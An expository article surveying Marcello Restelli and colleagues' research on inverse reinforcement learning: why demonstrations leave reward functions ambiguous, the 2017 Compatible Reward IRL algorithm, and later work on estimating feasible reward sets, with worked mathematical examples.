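# Marcello Restelli's work on inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions from demonstrations

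## Inverse reinforcement learning and why behavior does not determine a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behavior, a reward function under which that behavior is optimal. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and researchers model the agent as maximizing the long-run sum of those numbers. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behavior. For example, IRL might start from a log of the routes that drivers took and look for a reward function that makes those routes optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any given behavior.

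Marcello Restelli is a full professor of computer engineering at the Politecnico di Milano. According to the *Our Team* page of AIRLab, the university's artificial intelligence and robotics laboratory, he works mainly on the design and analysis of reinforcement learning algorithms. Many of his IRL papers are joint work with Matteo Pirotta and Alberto Maria Metelli, both of whom appear among the doctoral students in Restelli's *Curriculum Vitae*. His main papers on the subject are these:

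- 2016, with Pirotta: *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, a search for the reward under which small changes to the expert's policy bring the least gain.
- 2017, with Metelli and Pirotta: *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm that builds one reward from the expert's policy. Metelli's 2017 master's thesis, which Restelli supervised, has the same title.
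- 2017, with Davide Tateo, Pirotta and Andrea Bonarini: *Gradient-based minimization for multi-expert Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.
- 2020, with Giorgia Ramponi and Gianluca Drappo: *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, on inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning.
- 2020, with Metelli and Pirotta: *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian in inverse reinforcement learning*, a journal article.
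- 2021, with Metelli, Ramponi and Alessandro Concetti: *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, on estimating every reward that fits the behavior.
- 2023, with Metelli and Filippo Lazzati: *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on how many observations that estimate needs.
- 2024, with Riccardo Poiani, Gabriele Curti and Metelli: *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, on adding demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by at most a known amount.

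Several researchers share credit for these results. Metelli is the first author of four of the papers, and in a 2024 conference talk, *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he surveyed the 2021, 2023 and sub-optimal-expert papers, calling them "three of my papers". Some later work in the same line does not involve Restelli, including *Reward Compatibility* (2025), by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), by Kim, Deshmukh and other American researchers.

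### Why infer a reward at all

Behavioral cloning is a simpler way to learn from an expert, the agent (often a person) whose behavior the learner observes and assumes to be optimal. It copies the expert's choice of action in each state without inferring a reward. Metelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that cloning is simple, but objected that it needs a lot of data when the environment or the expert is random, generalizes poorly, and doesn't describe what the expert was trying to achieve.

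The Milan papers give two reasons for wanting a reward. The first, which answers that last complaint, is that a reward would help an observer understand the expert. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues added that people are uncomfortable describing their intent when asked and much more comfortable demonstrating what they believe to be right, because human behavior usually serves several objectives that may conflict. They appealed to experience and cited no experiment, but the claim seems plausible, since it is hard to write down exactly how you trade speed against safety when driving.

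The second reason is transfer, using a reward recovered in one environment to choose actions in another. Pirotta and Restelli listed several situations in which a reward still helps but a copied policy is of little use. The demonstrations may leave out part of the state space. The transition probabilities may change, and the best policy may change with them. The learner may also have a different body from the demonstrator. A humanoid robot cannot always execute the movements of a person it watches, but it can look for different movements that score well under the same reward.

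Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists infer preferences from behavior for much the same purpose. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the tax, so past behavior alone cannot show what a lower tax would do. A model of what car buyers want can at least produce a prediction. The survey also describes the largest published application of IRL known to Rawat and Rust, a route-preference model with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. So IRL can be useful at scale even when its ambiguity is unresolved, at least for recommending routes on roads like those in the data.

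But a reward meant to explain the expert's behavior has to explain it correctly, and a reward meant for new conditions has to rank actions there as the expert would.

### The model and the condition for a reward to fit

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor:

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$$

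Here $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1$$

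The Q-function is the expected long-run return from taking a given action now and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \text{ with action } a \,\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent earns $t$ steps from now.

The value of a state is the return from following the policy straight away, so it is the average of the Q-function over the policy's own choices:

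$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The advantage of an action is what the agent gains or loses by taking it once, compared with following the policy:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a positive advantage. It is enough to check single departures: if no one-step deviation from a policy ever pays, no longer plan of deviations pays either. The IRL problem takes the process without its reward, adds the expert's policy $\pi_E$, and asks for the missing piece:

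$$\text{find } r \text{ such that } A^{\pi_E}_r(s,a) \le 0 \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The subscript is a reminder that the advantage depends on the candidate reward. Ng and Russell characterized the solutions in 2000, and Metelli and colleagues restated their condition in 2021 as two requirements:

- If the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $A^{\pi_E}_r(s,a) = 0$.
- If the expert never takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $A^{\pi_E}_r(s,a) \le 0$.

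The zero in the first line follows from the definition of a state's value as an average over the actions the expert takes there. If none of these actions is better than the average, none can be worse, so they all equal it. The second line allows ties, so an action the expert never took may be exactly as good as the ones the expert did take. If the inequality is strict everywhere, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

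### Where the ambiguity comes from

The first requirement sets some differences to zero and the second constrains only the sign of the others, so a great many reward functions satisfy both.

The most extreme case is a constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward, every policy has the same return, all advantages are zero, and any behavior is optimal. This includes a reward of zero everywhere. Pirotta and Restelli faced this problem with rewards that are weighted sums of known features, because setting all the weights to zero trivially solves their equations. They used a common remedy, requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

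That constraint also addresses the ambiguity in the reward's scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every Q-function, value and advantage by the same number without changing their signs. We therefore cannot tell from behavior whether an expert cares a lot about everything or only a little. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, since the two experts would act alike in any environment.

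Reward shaping is subtler. It adds to the reward a term built from a function of the state, $\chi$, which researchers call a potential:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \chi(s') - \chi(s)$$

Each step's reward now adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\chi(s_0)$ from the starting state. The return of every policy that starts there changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the environment, any transformation of the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may change which policies are optimal.

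Suppose a driver is heading for the station, and the potential rises as the car gets closer. Under the original reward, the driver cares only about arriving. Under the shaped reward, the driver also gains a little for moving closer and loses it for moving away. The same routes are optimal under both rewards, so no record of the driving can distinguish them, even though they describe what the driver wants quite differently.

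The potential can take any value in each state. Metelli and colleagues showed in their 2017 paper that even the most flexible model of the expert's policy leaves as many degrees of freedom in the reward as there are states. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 entries, and the behavior leaves at least 100 dimensions undetermined.

The last source of ambiguity is how much worse the alternatives to the expert's actions were. Metelli and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an expert's choice shows that the chosen action is optimal, but not by how much. The demonstrations look the same whether the expert avoided an action because it was disastrous or because it was slightly worse.

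More data of the same kind does not resolve this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behavior cannot identify the reward, a point they credit to a 1998 paper by Russell.

### An example with two actions

A very small environment, adapted from one used by Poiani and colleagues, illustrates the problem. From state S0, the agent can take action A1 or A2. Both lead to state S1, where the agent receives no further reward. The expert always picks A1.

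Because nothing happens after S0, the Q-function there equals the immediate reward. The value of S0 under the expert's policy is the reward for A1. The advantage of A1 is therefore zero whatever the rewards are, and the advantage of A2 is the reward for A2 minus the reward for A1. Ng and Russell's condition then requires only that the reward for A1 be at least as large as the reward for A2, which is true of three candidates.

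| Rewards for (A1, A2) | Advantage of A1 | Advantage of A2 | The expert's attitude, if this is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | A1 is far better |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | −0.1 | A1 is slightly better |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either will do |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the possible pairs of rewards for A1 and A2 fill a square. Seeing the expert choose A1 rules out the half in which A2 has the higher reward, but seeing the same choice a thousand more times rules out nothing further.

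In this tiny environment, (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) represent the same preference in different units, because multiplying the first pair by 0.1 and adding 0.9 to both entries gives the second. The size of the gap matters once there is another reward to compare it with. If taking A1 also reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, an agent with the rewards (1, 0) would still take it, but an agent with (1, 0.9) would not.

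Earlier researchers added a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Maximum-margin methods choose the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. In this example, with rewards between 0 and 1, that reward is (1, 0). Maximum-entropy methods assume that the expert also values randomness in its choices, so better actions are more probable but worse ones still occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the resulting policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value.

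Under the maximum-entropy rule, the gap between the two rewards affects how often the expert chooses A1. An expert with the rewards (1, 0) would choose A1 about 73 percent of the time, one with (1, 0.9) about 52 percent, and one with (0, 0) half the time. But this information comes from the expert's lapses, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about how people lapse. The maximum-margin choice has even less support in this case, because nothing the expert did favors (1, 0) over (1, 0.9).

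How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's unknown reward but still produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. That may be enough for someone who wants a machine to do the same task in the same environment.

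This ambiguity is a bigger problem for someone who wants the machine to learn what a person intends. The natural way to check a learned reward is to test whether it makes the person's recorded choices optimal, and all three rewards in the table pass. Yet a system with the rewards (0, 0) would have no preference for A1, and one with (1, 0.9) would switch from A1 to A2 for a small saving, which is a serious mistake if the person avoided A2 because it was dangerous. The demonstrations alone cannot show whether either system has the wrong aim.

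## Building one reward from the expert's policy: the 2017 algorithm

A machine that acts on a learned reward needs a single reward function, so the IRL method has to choose one from the many that fit the demonstrations. Several early methods did this by repeatedly proposing a reward, computing the best policy for it, comparing that policy with the expert's, and adjusting the reward. Each round means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, which is slow and usually requires access to the environment. In 2016 and 2017, Restelli and two colleagues found a way to avoid this repetition by applying calculus to the expert's policy.

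### The 2016 method: make the gradient as small as possible

Suppose a policy depends smoothly on some adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be its expected return. The gradient of $J$ lists how fast the return changes as each parameter changes. If the expert's parameters are optimal, no small change improves the return, so the gradient there is zero. Pirotta and Restelli used this fact in reverse. They held the expert's parameters $\theta_E$ fixed and looked for the reward weights $\omega$ that make the gradient smallest:

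$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \left\| \nabla_\theta J(\theta_E, \omega) \right\|$$

In the main case the reward is a weighted sum of features. For example, a driver's policy might have a single parameter, the usual speed, and the reward might have two features, progress and comfort. Suppose driving slightly faster increases progress at a rate of 2 and reduces comfort at a rate of 3. Weights of 0.6 on progress and 0.4 on comfort make the two effects cancel, so these are the weights that give the driver no reason to change speed.

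When the reward is a weighted sum, finding the weights takes only linear algebra. On a control problem with five dimensions and 1,000 demonstrations, Pirotta and Restelli's linear-algebra version ran in under two seconds. Their iterative version, which also handles other forms of reward, took between four minutes and an hour, depending on how it estimated the gradients.

Sometimes no weights bring the gradient to zero, perhaps because the expert is not optimal or the features are wrong. The method then returns the reward that gives the expert the least incentive to change its policy. Pirotta and Restelli warned that this reward is reliable only if the remaining gradient is small. Otherwise, the best policy for the recovered reward can be arbitrarily different from the expert's.

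Restelli later worked with Ramponi and colleagues to adapt the approach to demonstrators who are still learning. Other researchers have kept the inner reinforcement learning problem and tried to reduce the computation it requires. The method in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, still solves for a policy under each candidate reward but approximates the matrix that takes the most computation.

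The main weakness of the 2016 method is that someone has to choose the features by hand. For the mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, Pirotta and Restelli used a hand-tuned 7 × 7 grid of features over the car's possible states. If an expert cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights can express it. A zero gradient is also weak evidence of a maximum, because the gradient is zero at minima and saddle points too.

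### Building the features from the demonstrations

Metelli and colleagues addressed both problems in 2017 with an algorithm called Compatible Reward IRL. It takes the expert's trajectories and a family of policies with adjustable parameters as input. It doesn't need reward features or transition probabilities, and it never computes an optimal policy for a candidate reward.

The algorithm starts with behavioral cloning, choosing the policy parameters that make the expert's recorded actions most probable. It uses the cloned policy only to construct the reward, not to choose the learner's actions.

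The next step is to find the Q-functions that are compatible with this policy. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, relates the two:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm estimates $d$ from the recorded visits and the cloned policy. Setting the gradient to zero gives one linear equation per policy parameter, and the unknowns are the values of $Q$ at the state-action pairs the expert visited. Geometrically, $Q$ must be orthogonal to the gradient of the log-policy, with each pair weighted by $d$.

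The set of solutions is called a null space. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives a set of perpendicular vectors that can be combined to produce every solution. Metelli and colleagues used these vectors as value features.

Extracting the immediate reward from a Q-function would require the transition probabilities. The algorithm avoids this by subtracting from each value feature $\phi_i$ its average over the policy's choices in the same state:

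$$\psi_i(s,a) = \phi_i(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, \phi_i(s,a')$$

The result is an advantage, which the algorithm uses as a reward feature. This is reward shaping with the value function as the potential, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### Using curvature to choose one reward

Every weighted sum of these reward features makes the gradient zero. To find which sums put the expert at a maximum, the algorithm estimates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to the policy parameters. Its eigenvalues measure curvature in different directions. If all are negative, any small change to the parameters lowers the return, so the expert's policy is a local maximum. If all are positive, it is a local minimum, and mixed signs indicate a saddle point.

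Many rewards may pass this test, so Metelli and colleagues chose the one under which small departures from the expert's policy reduce expected return the most. Like the older maximum-margin rule, this choice is a convention unsupported by the expert's behavior.

There are two natural ways to make the preference exact. One makes the least steep direction as steep as possible, by minimizing the largest eigenvalue. The other minimizes the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Both lead to optimization problems that are too slow for most realistic tasks, so the algorithm takes a shortcut:

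1. Compute a separate Hessian for each reward feature.
2. Discard features whose Hessians have eigenvalues of mixed sign.
3. Reverse the sign of features that put the expert at a minimum.
4. Weight each remaining feature in proportion to the size of its trace.

$$\omega_i = -\frac{\mathrm{tr}_i}{\|\mathrm{tr}\|_2}$$

Two features with traces of −3 and −4, for instance, get weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The shortcut works because a sum of matrices with no positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by a positive weight, has no positive eigenvalues either. But it can miss the best reward, because a discarded feature might have been useful in combination with others. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by other researchers, reuses the shortcut with options, which are policies for parts of a task.

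Minimizing the trace can also leave the return relatively flat in one direction. Metelli's master's thesis compared the criteria on a control problem with two interacting dimensions. Minimizing the largest eigenvalue gave two similar curvatures, about −28,000 and −22,000. Minimizing the trace gave about −294,000 in one direction and only −1,600 in the other, so a learner could drift much further in the second direction while losing little return.

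### How much the policy can reveal

Metelli and colleagues introduced the term policy rank for the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the action probabilities. For a policy with $k$ parameters, they proved that

$$\mathrm{rank}(\pi_\theta) \le \min\left(k,\; |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - |\mathcal{S}|\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first limit is obvious, since $k$ parameters cannot produce more than $k$ independent changes. The second follows because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Raising one of them lowers others, which removes one degree of freedom per state.

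The rank is the number of independent constraints that the policy places on the Q-function, which explains why at least one dimension per state stays open. A policy with few parameters leaves more dimensions open, at least $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - k$ for $k$ parameters. Extra parameters may be redundant. In one of Metelli's experiments, a policy with 240 parameters had a rank of only 195.

A richer policy family rules out more rewards, but Metelli and colleagues argued that a reward may overfit if it has to account for every detail of a complex policy, and that a simpler family encourages generalization.

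### A one-step example

A small example shows what the algorithm's test can and cannot establish. The agent starts in state s or state t with equal probability, chooses A1 or A2, and stops. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of A1 to $\sigma(\theta)$ in s and $\sigma(2\theta)$ in t, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. The expert has $\theta = \ln 2$, so it chooses A1 with probability 2/3 in s and 4/5 in t.

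| State and action | Visit weight $d$ | Derivative of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, A1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| s, A2 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1/9 |
| t, A1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 4/25 |
| t, A2 | 1/10 | −8/5 | −4/25 |

Write $g_s$ and $g_t$ for how much more A1 is worth than A2 in each state. The products in the last column give the one equation that the Q-function must satisfy:

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\, g_s + \tfrac{4}{25}\, g_t = 0$$

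There are four unknown values and one equation, so three value features remain. One raises the values of both actions in s equally, and another does the same in t. Both features give zero advantages, because neither makes one action better than the other. The last feature sets $g_t = 1$ and $g_s = -1.44$.

If A2 is worth 0 in both states, the return under this reward is

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-1.44\,\sigma(\theta) + \sigma(2\theta)\right]$$

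At the expert's parameter, the return is −0.08, the slope is zero, and the second derivative is about −0.14, so the expert is at a local maximum and the algorithm accepts the reward. But as $\theta$ goes to minus infinity, the policy always chooses A2 and the return rises to 0, so the expert would do better under this reward by never choosing A1.

A policy that can treat the states separately would do better still, with a return of 0.5 from taking A2 in s and A1 in t. Lazzati and colleagues later proposed a global check, which scores a reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward. Here the shortfall would be 0.58.

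The recovered reward also fails Ng and Russell's condition, since A2 has a positive advantage in s. Because this expert takes both actions in both states, the condition holds only if A1 and A2 are equally good in each state. The algorithm removed exactly those rewards when it computed advantages. A separate parameter for each state would have forced $g_s$ and $g_t$ to zero and left no reward. The preference for A1 in t and A2 in s therefore comes from the assumption that one parameter governs both states. Passing the Hessian test shows only that the expert's policy is locally optimal within the chosen family of policies, which is much weaker than showing that it is optimal among all policies.

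### The experiments

Metelli and colleagues tested the algorithm on three standard problems. In Taxi, a driver on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination. In the linear-quadratic problem, the learner has to bring a number back to zero, with penalties for both distance from zero and effort. In Car on the Hill, a car has to reach the top quickly without going too fast. The main measure was how quickly a new learner improved when it trained on the recovered reward.

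| Problem | Demonstrations | Compared with | Result for the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 100 trajectories; noise 0 or 0.1 | True reward, cloning, maximum-entropy IRL, a linear-programming method | Faster learning than with the true reward at both noise levels |
| Linear-quadratic control | 20 trajectories | True reward, its advantage function, the 2016 method with two sets of features | Learner came closer to the expert's parameter, and faster |
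| Car on the Hill | 20 trajectories; noise 0.1 | True reward, cloning | Faster learning than with the true reward; better final policy than cloning |

Noise here is the probability that a random action replaces the expert's intended one. Cloning copied these mistakes, which badly hurt its performance in Taxi. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Metelli and colleagues objected that the Taxi comparison was unfair because the new algorithm assumed the kind of policy that had generated the data and cloning did not. The published paper includes cloning with and without noise in its policy model, and still reports that cloning is very sensitive to noise.

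The comparison with other IRL methods is harder to interpret. In Taxi, Metelli and colleagues gave the other methods the features their own algorithm had built. When Metelli instead supplied 100 features from a different automatic method, the linear-programming method beat the trace shortcut at both noise levels. The curvature rule seems to work well mainly with the features designed for it.

More data did not always help either. With a noisy Taxi expert, a larger demonstration set contained more of the expert's mistakes, and the recovered reward did not penalize them.

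### Why the recovered reward was faster to learn from

Learners did better with the recovered reward than with the true one, which Metelli and colleagues described as unexpected. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2020) reported the same advantage in learning speed in *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian in inverse reinforcement learning*, a longer journal version of the work.

The way the recovered reward is built explains much of the faster learning. The true Taxi reward gives 20 points for a successful delivery and takes away one point per step, so a learner has to work out which early moves led to the delivery. An advantage already includes the long-run consequences of each action, so a learner can judge a move as soon as it makes it. In the thesis's noise-free version of Car on the Hill, a learner using the recovered reward matched the expert after one iteration.

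The preference for high curvature helps too. In the linear-quadratic problem, Metelli measured a curvature of about −28,700 at the expert's policy under the recovered reward and −6.4 under the true one. Scale may explain part of that gap, since multiplying a reward by a constant also multiplies its curvature. But in the plots, the recovered reward also penalizes the regions the expert avoided much more heavily than the true reward does, which pushes a learner back towards the expert's behavior.

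These results don't show that the algorithm found the true reward. Learners improved faster with the recovered reward than with the true one, so learning speed cannot be a test for the true reward. In the linear-quadratic experiments, the 2016 method with squared features recovered the original reward almost exactly, yet learners still progressed more slowly with it than with the 2017 reward. In Car on the Hill, Metelli wrote that the recovered rewards looked "significantly different" from the original. They were good training signals because they contained much of the solution.

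Economists who work on the same problem say explicitly that they are choosing a single reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalization to select one of the rewards that produce the same behavior. Metelli and colleagues' preference for the sharpest maximum similarly selects one reward, but the result is easier to mistake for a discovery about the expert.

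### Unvisited actions and the choice of policy family

The algorithm defines a reward only for the state-action pairs that appear in the demonstrations, so training a learner requires assigning rewards to the rest. For Taxi, Metelli gave every unvisited pair the lowest reward of any visited pair. For linear-quadratic control, unvisited pairs received a penalty that grew with distance from the expert's data, and without it learning was slow and erratic. So some of the method's success comes from a rule that encourages the learner to stay close to what the expert did. The rule is sensible for imitation, but it treats an action the expert never needed the same as one the expert avoided because it was dangerous.

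The result also depends on the policy family. If the family cannot represent the expert, cloning finds the closest available policy and the algorithm builds its features around that policy. Metelli thought this would often do little harm, since the learner never acts on the clone. In Car on the Hill, the cloned policy earned much less than the expert, yet the reward built from it still led to near-expert performance. But Metelli had no bound on how an error in the cloned policy affects the reward, and listed finding one as future work.

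Both limits are relevant to transfer. The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the Taxi comparison also doubted that the rewards would still work if the transition probabilities or the available actions changed. In all the published tests, learners trained in the environment where the expert had acted. Metelli acknowledged in the thesis that he had not evaluated transfer, and expected a learner using these rewards to reproduce the expert's policy. He suggested that demonstrators who tried almost every action might produce more transferable rewards, because the algorithm would have fewer gaps to fill with penalties.

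## Estimating every reward that fits the behavior: the 2021 and 2023 papers

The 2017 algorithm picked a single reward by convention. In 2021 Metelli, Restelli and colleagues postponed that choice and set out to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. An environment and a policy determine exactly one such set, and it includes the expert's own reward if the expert is optimal. So it makes sense to ask how much data a learner needs to estimate the set accurately, however someone later picks a reward from it.

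### A formula for the whole set

Ng and Russell's condition tests a reward that someone has already proposed. Metelli and colleagues turned it into a formula that generates every reward in the set:

$$r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0\} \;+\; V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for actions the expert never takes and 0 for the rest. Each $\zeta(s,a)$ can be any nonnegative number, so the first term is a penalty on the actions the expert never takes. The other terms are reward shaping with $-V$ as the potential, where $V$ can assign any number to each state. $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the expert's policy, and $-\zeta(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action the expert never takes.

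In the earlier example with state S0, both actions lead to S1, which has a value of zero because no further reward can be earned there. The formula gives A1 a reward of $V(S0)$ and A2 a reward of $V(S0)$ minus the penalty.

| Rewards for (A1, A2) | V(S0) | Penalty on A2 | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | No, because the penalty is negative |

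The formula also shows how little a deterministic expert reveals about the reward. In the earlier case of 100 states and 4 actions, $V$ accounts for the 100 dimensions that no behavior can determine. The penalties account for the other 300, and the expert's behavior restricts only their signs.

### How estimation errors carry over to the set

A learner usually has to estimate both the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. To find out what errors in these estimates do, Metelli and colleagues took a reward from the true set, kept its $V$ and $\zeta$, and substituted the estimated policy $\hat{\pi}_E$ and transition model $\hat{p}$. The result is a reward $\hat{r}$ in the estimated set, and it satisfies

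$$|r - \hat{r}| \;\le\; \zeta\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E = 0,\ \hat{\pi}_E > 0\} \;+\; \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} (p - \hat{p})\,V(s')\Big|$$

for each state and action. The first term appears only where the learner wrongly believes that the expert takes an action. How often the expert takes it is irrelevant. A single observation in each state eliminates this term if the expert is deterministic. An expert who randomizes is harder to handle, because the reverse comparison, from the estimated set back to the true one, requires the learner to find every action the expert uses.

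The second term weights errors in the transition model by the value of the states involved. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the learner's estimate moves 5 percentage points of probability from a state worth 10 to a state worth 0. The reward then shifts by 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45.

### Why transfer can fail

An accurate estimate of the set is not enough for transfer if the rewards in it make different actions optimal in the new environment. Suppose that in a second environment, A2 leads back to S0 instead of on to S1, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the rewards (1, 0), repeating A2 earns nothing and A1 earns 1, so the agent should take A1. Under (1, 0.9), repeating A2 forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 and A1 is still worth 1, so the agent should take A2.

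Both rewards fit the original demonstrations perfectly, but they make opposite behaviors optimal. If the expert's reward is (1, 0) and the learner picks (1, 0.9), the learner will return to S0 forever and earn nothing under the expert's reward.

Metelli and colleagues recognized this problem and ruled it out by assumption. They required every reward that is feasible in the source environment, where the expert acted, to be feasible in the target environment too:

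$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{target}} \supseteq \mathcal{R}_{\text{source}}$$

The target set is defined by the policy that the expert would follow in the new environment. The assumption requires all the rewards that fit the demonstrations to share an optimal policy there, which is close to assuming that the demonstrations already determine what to do. No expert meets this requirement in the example, because the rewards (1, 0) make A1 the only optimal action in the second environment, while (1, 0.9) make A2 the only one.

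Metelli and colleagues defended the assumption as unavoidable in their setting, because the learner has no information about how the expert would act in the target environment and the demonstrations do not show how bad the rejected actions were. They mentioned two ways around it. The learner could watch the expert in several environments, or it could assume, much as maximum-entropy methods do, that the expert randomizes according to the Q-function. Both require more than a single deterministic expert can supply.

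This is a fair defense, but it means the theorems bound only the harm from having too little data, since the assumption rules out harm from ambiguity.

Under this assumption, the paper shows that the gap between the optimal Q-functions for the true and estimated rewards is at most the discounted sum of the reward errors along the paths that the two optimal policies take. A learner can therefore tolerate poor reward estimates for actions that no good policy would use.

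### TRAVEL: choosing where to sample

This result suggests where a learner should collect its data. Metelli and colleagues let the learner query a generative model with any state and action. Each query returns a sampled next state and the expert's action in the queried state. They also assumed that the expert is deterministic and that the target environment has known transition probabilities and the same states and actions as the source.

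The simplest strategy is to query every state and action equally often. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, an accuracy of $\epsilon$ and a target discount factor of $\gamma'$, this takes a number of queries on the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma')^2 (1-\gamma)^2\, \epsilon^2}$$

for rewards of at most 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. As far as the paper's authors knew, this was the first result on sample complexity for IRL, meaning the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Their second algorithm, TRAVEL, spends its queries more selectively by repeating four steps:

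1. Use an IRL algorithm of the user's choice to pick a reward from the current estimate of the feasible set.
2. Find the policies that are nearly optimal for that reward in the target environment.
3. Allocate the next batch of queries to minimize the largest reward error that those policies could accumulate.
4. Make the queries, update the estimates, and stop once the bound on that error is small enough.

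The worse an action is in the target environment, the fewer queries it receives.

The first test used a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the center. An agent trying to cross the obstacle bounced back with probability 0.8 in the source environment and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the targets. Behavioral cloning worked when the probability stayed at 0.8 and got worse as the target differed more from the source. TRAVEL selected rewards by maximizing the smallest gap between the expert's action and the alternatives, and these rewards led to optimal policies.

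The second test compared the two sampling strategies on a chain of six states with ten actions. TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better with very few samples.

In a third test, on 200 randomly generated environments, Metelli and colleagues found that the choice of reward, which the paper had postponed, still affected the results. They paired TRAVEL with four rules for selecting a reward. When they picked one at random from the estimated set, the error fell with more data but did not easily approach zero. The other three rules, which were less arbitrary, converged faster.

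### How many samples the whole set requires

The 2021 guarantee covers one reference reward at a time: for a given reward in the true set, the estimated set very probably contains one close to it. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues, again with Restelli, asked for closeness across all the rewards at once. They measured it with the Hausdorff distance between the true set $\mathcal{R}$ and the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$:

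$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}, \hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\left\{ \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \inf_{\hat{r} \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat{r}),\;\; \sup_{\hat{r} \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat{r}) \right\}$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and time step. The first part is the greatest distance from any reward in the true set to its nearest neighbor in the estimated set. The second part is the same quantity with the sets swapped, and the distance between the sets is the larger of the two values.

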